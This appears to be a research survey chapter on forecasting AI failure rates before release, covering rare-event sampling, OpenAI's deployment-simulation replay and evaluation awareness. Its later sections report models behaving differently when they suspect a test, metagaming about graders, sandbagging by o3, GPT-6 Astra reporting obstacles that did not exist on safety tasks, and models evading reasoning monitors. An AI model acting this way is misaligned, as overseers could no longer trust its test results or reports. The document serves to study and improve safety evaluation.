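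Several other methods choose prompts as well as answers, or avoid building an altered model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes learning which inputs a model tends to get wrong, sampling those more heavily, and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. At the lower rate, plain sampling would need about 100 million queries to be that precise. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, but samples more heavily from partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

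Importance sampling with an altered model requires access to the original model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts lead to answers over 1,000 words, 10% of those lead to answers over 2,000, and 10% of those to answers over 4,000, the chance of an answer over 4,000 words is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers, so testers don't have to wait for a one-in-1,000 event to occur by chance.

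Eshra and colleagues applied this method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. This is useful progress because replaying past conversations loses precision when failures are this rare. But the prompts came from a mathematical formula, not from users, and the researchers say the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in deployment. The method also requires a behaviour that varies by degree, such as answer length, so it doesn't suit one that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent deleting a database.

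In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that some of these methods estimate the probability of failure as zero when their search finds no failures, while others tend to overestimate it. In their experiments on very small models, the best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. For catastrophic failures, developers should usually prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

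### Attackers who adapt

An attacker's persistence is easier to model than their ability to adapt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts per harmful request to estimate the attack success rate after many more. The method is suited to an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from the same supply, but not to one who learns from each refusal.

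Rewording a request can change the risk enormously, even when the rewording isn't meant to get past the safeguards. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without that aim. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and an attacker can choose another. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the wordings to reliably forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the wordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which makes this task much easier than predicting a new attack.

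A skilled attack by testers can provide much more evidence than a passive test. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. About 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would provide the same amount of evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a procedure that breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence. Testers can measure these success rates only by trying the procedure on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and for rare catastrophic harms there may be no such models. Kaur considers the effect of adaptive attacks on rare-harm estimates the most important open question for her bounds.

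Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue forecasting after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This would pick up some changes in what users and attackers do. They did not test this, and it would help only if attackers' early attempts came close enough to success to raise the scores before one worked.

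## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates before release

Tests for rare failures need special methods because examples are scarce. For more common failures, a developer with an existing product can use its users' past conversations as a large and realistic test set. To find out how often chatbot B will give wrong doses, the pharmacy could take last month's conversations with chatbot A and see how B would have replied.

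OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested its forecasts against what new versions of ChatGPT did after release.

### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
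3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the sample is random, topics appear in it about as often as customers raise them, so the pharmacy doesn't have to guess what share of questions will be about doses. Replayed conversations also contain few signs that they are tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% of genuine conversations it labelled that way.

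The earlier turns of the replay are less realistic, because A wrote all the previous replies. If A always asks customers what else they are taking, the replay will include the answer even if B would never have asked. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but doing so could matter more for a product where the chatbot has to ask the right questions.

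### The GPT-5 experiment

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine include inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished work.

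Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting baselines. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each failure rate will be the same as the last model's. The Challenging Prompts baseline uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

To convert failure rates on these prompts into forecasts for ordinary use, the researchers fitted an equation for each behaviour:

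log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts, q is its rate in production, and α and β come from the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line. The baseline also covers only nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them kinds of disallowed content.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with their main forecasts, which came from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but OpenAI did not have the main forecasts when it released the model.

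### Whether failures became more or less common

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three upgrades and the nine behaviours that Challenging Prompts covers, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got 12 of the 13 directions right (92%), and Challenging Prompts got seven (54%). The simulation was right in every case that Challenging Prompts got right, and in five more. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation got the direction of changes this large right 84% of the time.

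Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts could only predict no change, which counted as an error. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of the ten changes right and Challenging Prompts got seven, a much smaller gap. Only four of the 13 changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

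Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for eight and Challenging Prompts for nine, hardly better than chance. These errors matter less for a release decision, since a developer can usually accept a rate that changes by a fifth.

### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its simulated forecasts, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in each of three releases), forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

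That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and any method that reflects this will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

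| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation is most useful when a behaviour's rate changes substantially. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that changed less. One of the eight was lying about tools, where it forecast a tripling almost exactly. A developer can't know in advance which group a behaviour will fall into, so it can't pick the more accurate method for each one.

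Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five underestimated the failure rate.

For their formal comparison, Williams and colleagues used a different measure of error. If a share q of replies show a behaviour and the forecast was p, the score is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. This measure gives a lot of weight to common behaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and that cost more than missing calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

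Averaged over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Its large gain on lying about tools did not make up for its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Because the average depended so heavily on these three behaviours, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, but it gives no evidence of one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% but not this comparison.

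The simulation had a lower error than Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so Challenging Prompts gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

Even this result needs some care, because the p-values changed as the researchers revised their forecasts and corrected mistakes.

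| Stage | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, made before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a typing error that had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers corrected them and say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. To their credit, they report all three stages, but the only forecasts they made before release did not clearly beat either baseline.

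### The calculator-hacking forecast

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model presents a calculation as a web search. The predicted rate was 17 cases per million replies, and the observed rate was 352. GPT-5.2's rate had been 110, so anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors by running one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. If the environment were perfect, the rate in this simulation would match production, apart from chance. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in production. Then

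r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the total forecast error. The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If the simulated environment halves a rate but the old conversations provoke the behaviour 1.5 times as often, the forecast is only 25% too low.

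The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so a small difference in how the simulation offered that tool could have removed most opportunities for it.

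This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But the developer can measure the environment's error for a new model only after release, once users have had conversations with it. Before release, the developer can run the same check on the old model and hope that the error is similar for the new one. That would not work for a behaviour that depends on something only the new model does.

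### Rates that move within one release

A model's failure rate can vary from week to week after release, so there may be no single rate to forecast. Williams and colleagues looked at weekly figures for the earlier models and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. The reverse was true only for the behaviours that changed most.

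Some of this movement comes from OpenAI editing the model's instructions and making other adjustments while the model is in service, and the analysis can't separate these effects from changes in what people ask. Whatever the cause, an error of 1.5 looks better given that the rate being predicted also changes.

The researchers sampled old conversations from a wide period to get a broad mix. They now think sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

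### Finding a failure that was not on the list

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure, because the auditor reads replies to ordinary requests as well as to prompts written with a particular failure in mind. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch.

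This is a single success, achieved in hindsight on an easy case. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so an audit that missed it would have been of little use.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of production found no new misaligned behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. The prediction's threshold, about 0.003%, comes from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

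The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit detected calculator hacking. A better test would be to plant ten examples each of several invented misbehaviours in the sample and count how many of the misbehaviours the auditor reports.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A chatbot's next reply is fairly easy to replay, but a coding agent's session is harder. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. The developer also can't run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might delete the data the test is meant to protect.

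Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
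- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of a session and asked which was real. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

That is a large improvement, but it shows only that this judge could not tell the difference. The researchers also adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. More relevant evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, where OpenAI says the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

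The original session helps least when the new model takes different steps from the old one. The simulator has to invent the most when a model tries something nobody has tried before, which is the behaviour a safety team wants to learn about. In a later account of its alignment measurements, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, and that it must keep checking whether the results still predict behaviour in live use.

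### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Failure rates predicted from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models was better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing a product.

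*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Of the forecasts made from WildChat, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Rankings of the models by how often they showed each behaviour had an average correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and production. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in production, although the conversations are older than the behaviour.

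Forecasts based on WildChat had average errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools as for the rest. A few extreme misses can dominate an average like this, but the weakness makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Grading without the model's written reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average.

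Researchers can also use the public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973).

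They caution that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the exercise with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out bias. Agreement between two tests also doesn't show that either predicts behaviour in production, because both could be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. To find out, the other developers would have to measure the same behaviours in their own traffic.

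### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts, which should provide a growing record of how accurate they are, but so far their accuracy has been hard to assess.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases". It forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI could not fairly check those forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority.

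The new card reports a forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no significant difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 on harassment. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in measurement rather than better models. A buyer comparing the two cards would see a sixfold improvement that may not exist.

OpenAI now forecasts changes in behaviour by comparing simulations of the old and new models, so that errors common to both cancel. It expected Sol to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, that rule could flag about two changes when nothing had changed.

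The simulation environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures exclude the error from using old conversations, so they don't measure how accurate the forecasts for Sol were.

For coding agents, the simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. This is the strongest evidence in the later cards that the method can forecast how agents will behave, although staff at an AI company are unusual users.

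By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast a decrease in serious actions. On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 by Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 by Sol. Because these counts are small, chance alone means the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The total fell even though at least one type of action, searching for credentials, was flagged more often.

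Astra's forecast also has a weakness that the ChatGPT study largely avoided. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness barely changed the result, but that removes only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion.

Measured realism has also fallen. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 47.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, 42% for Sol and 42.6% for Astra. OpenAI used a newer judge for Sol and Astra, and if it is better at spotting simulations, that alone could explain the fall.

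### Other products and larger changes

OpenAI produced all of these accuracy figures for its own models, using its own models as graders. Any harm those graders can't detect is therefore missing from both the forecasts and the observed rates.

The ChatGPT results also leave out a good deal of traffic: business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not share their data. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats. The pharmacy's chatbot would also be excluded if it uses OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface. The pharmacy could replay its own records, which would represent its customers much better than ChatGPT's or WildChat's. But it would have fewer records, and even with OpenAI's samples the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

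The most important untested case is a large change in what the system can do. The four GPT-5 releases came out within about seven months and did broadly the same job. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about sudden jumps. Suppose the pharmacy lets chatbot B order medicines as well as answer questions. Last month's records contain no orders, because A could not place them, so replaying a million conversations would reveal almost nothing about how often B orders the wrong drug. The pharmacy would first have to collect new conversations, perhaps by offering the service to a few hundred customers and having a pharmacist approve every order.

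## When a system recognises that it is being tested

Traditional tests, unlike replayed conversations, are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in tests and in deployment. If it does, a larger test set or a better grader will not correct the resulting error in the forecast.

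### How awareness biases a failure rate

Suppose a model fails at rate f₁ when it takes a conversation for a test and f₀ when it doesn't. Let a be the share of test conversations that it takes for tests, and b the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. If the conversations are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (a − b)(f₁ − f₀)

The first bracket is how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than in use. The second is how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. If either is zero, suspicion adds no error to the forecast. For GPT-5.2, the first bracket is about 0.94 on traditional tests, so nearly all of any effect of suspicion on behaviour would become forecast error. On replayed conversations, the first bracket is close to zero.

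Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives wrong doses in 1% of the conversations it labels as real and 0.2% of those it labels as tests. With GPT-5.2's labelling rates, it would give wrong doses in about 0.21% of test conversations and about 0.96% of real conversations with customers.

Test awareness can also make a forecast wrong about whether behaviour in deployment will improve or worsen. If the old version of the chatbot recognised half of the tests and the new one recognises 95%, the rate measured in tests falls from 0.6% to 0.24%, even though both versions treat customers equally well.

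A difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in deployment does not prove that the model recognised the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that mistakes a cybersecurity test for a real job, but acts differently after release because its actual job is different.

### Three measures of awareness

The simplest way to measure this recognition is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried this on nine models, using 1,000 transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. The best models scored lower on ordinary chats, between 0.71 and 0.77.

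This measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, and it may not do so unprompted. The question itself can make a model more likely to treat a conversation as a test, and all nine models answered "test" too often. The same bias may partly explain GPT-5.2's 5.38% for real conversations.

A second measure is how often a model's output includes an unprompted remark that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for these remarks in the model's written reasoning. This measure is more relevant to forecasting behaviour, because an unprompted suspicion is more likely to affect what the model does next. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was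 probably fictional.

The third measure is metagaming, or reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the task's scenario. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains why this is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it knows it is dealing with a real customer. Such a model may also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

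Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model's output identified the run as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share of runs with such statements stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test, so counting only remarks about alignment tests would have missed much of the change. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, which the researchers noticed only by reading many transcripts by hand.

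Metagaming seems to be much rarer in real use than in tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, whereas the released o3 did it in 58.3% of test runs with an impossible coding task. These rates come from different models, and an impossible task gives a model more reason to think about its grader than an ordinary chat does.

### Evidence that models behave better in tests

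People usually expect a model to behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. If so, f₁ would be lower than f₀ in the formula, and the test would make the model look safer than it is.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Because the researchers changed the awareness directly, this is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a comparison between runs in which the model happened to mention a test and runs in which it didn't.

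*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a newer model that supports the same conclusion. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

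Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with exploitable flaws from an ordinary coding benchmark, it cheated there too, and overall it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots' ranking of the two models doesn't carry over to ordinary work. The evidence is thin, since the work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

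### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they compared had lower success rates in the test than in real situations that called for a comparable decision.

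Infobae, a news site, reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points between results on a test called "Respecting warnings" and results in real cases, which came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A model that respected 80% of warnings in real use could therefore have scored from about 43% to 70% in the test.

The models said in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, compared with 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings and 22.8% when they guessed the opposite aim, resisting prompt injection.

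A warning that an agent finds in a file looks a lot like an instruction planted by an attacker, so the agent may wrongly guess that it is in a prompt-injection test and ignore the warning in order to pass.

These success rates alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour. A suspicious-looking warning could make a model both guess "prompt injection" and ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested this by varying what they told the model. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong aim lowered the rate.

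The experiment is good evidence that the guessed aim matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from guessing. Infobae notes that the researchers only roughly matched test cases to real ones. If real warnings are generally plainer than the test's, the models would do better in real use even if they never suspected they were being tested. However, the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong aim, as we would expect if guessing were an important cause.

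### Whether the ranking survives

OpenAI reported that the models' order in the warnings test still tended to hold in production. However, six models give only 15 pairs to compare, and all six came from one company.

A ranking could still mislead if models differ greatly in how often they guess a test's aim correctly. Suppose two models are equally careful, and each succeeds 61.3% of the time when it guesses the aim correctly and 22.8% when it guesses the opposite. If one guesses correctly in 80% of runs and the other in 40%, they will score about 54% and 38%. A buyer would see a 15-point gap in safety, though the models differ only in how often they guess the aim correctly.

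Other research also suggests that whether a test overstates or understates risk depends on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the harmful requests in FORTRESS. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated one as a test of its boundaries.

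*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme example, a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks. The model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help with such things by adding a prompt that said somebody would grade it and making the grader clearly visible. The speed-camera comparison fails here because the model behaved worse when it expected a grade. The result shows that bad training can cause this behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

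These results are compatible if models tend to do what they predict the grader wants. A test makes a model look too safe when the test's aim is obvious and the grader wants good behaviour, but it can make the model look worse than it will be in use if the model misidentifies the aim or has learned that graders reward cheating. The sign of f₁ − f₀ can therefore differ between two tests of the same model, so a developer can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed safety margin to every score.

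### Deliberate underperformance

On capability tests, the main worry is that a model will do worse than it can. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. A score that is too low could lead a company to choose weaker safeguards.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly, and its new model could answer 70%. If the model deliberately fails one in five of the questions it could answer, it will score 56%. Repeating the test would give about the same score, so a narrow confidence interval would not be reassuring.

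OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed when it had a reason to. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. o3 took misaligned actions in 1.7% of runs late in its capability training and in 10.8% after release. Metagaming in the same test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between those two stages.

The researchers also ran a version in which scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Awareness of the test grew significantly during capability training in the original version but not in this one. The model was therefore reasoning about the test in response to the incentive, not just out of learned habit. But o3 was told plainly what it would lose by scoring high, which rarely happens in a real capability test, so 10.8% is not an estimate of how often models hide dangerous abilities.

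In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave two broad reasons why a model might underperform on a test, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would lower its score on a test of how well it can deceive. Or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to hold back. Anthropic added that models may recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand the monitoring around them better, than researchers believe.

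A recent case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. Researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's description of a follow-up test that used matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

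In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly.

A model's motive for holding back doesn't change its score, but it helps predict where else the model will hold back. A reluctant model should hold back mainly on topics that look dubious to it, while a strategic one could do so wherever a low score would benefit it. OpenAI could measure the gap only because Astra tried harder under the other description. A model that held back equally under both would have shown no gap.

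### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which reduces the first bracketed term in the formula. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. OpenAI has turned failures seen in internal use into tests for a long-running model, and found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging because few developers report such a link. However, OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring in the same period.

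OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise that an environment is a test, even if it seemed realistic to the last generation. More capable models are better at spotting made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Such obstacles are very hard to remove. For example, a test of whether an agent respects warnings has to contain a warning.

Developers may also be improving the wrong details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. If so, authentic-looking emails and file names would do little for a test in which an assistant comes across an implausible chance to blackmail its boss. The same study found that removing instructions that tell a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable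 models. Those instructions are easy to remove, but the test then no longer applies to a product that uses them.

Replayed traffic avoids implausible tasks because the tasks came from real users. For coding agents, though, simulated tools can still provide clues that it is a test, as they may have done for Astra. Ordinary traffic also contains few chances to do something catastrophic, so developers still have to invent those situations, and these are probably among the easiest to recognise as tests.

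### Checking awareness in tests and in use

Developers can also measure awareness in both testing and deployment, and trust the test more when the two rates are close, but this works only if they can detect the awareness. In a test of whether a model falsifies records, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capability training to 2.7% after release, and its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. Training a model not to write such thoughts could easily make awareness harder to detect, since the model may learn to avoid detection.

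Newer models give more cause for concern. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Claude Mythos acted as though it were in a test but left no trace of this in its reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If a future model shows fewer signs of evaluation awareness, it may be less aware of being tested, or the measure may have failed to detect its awareness.

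Anthropic tries to address this by looking inside the network. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

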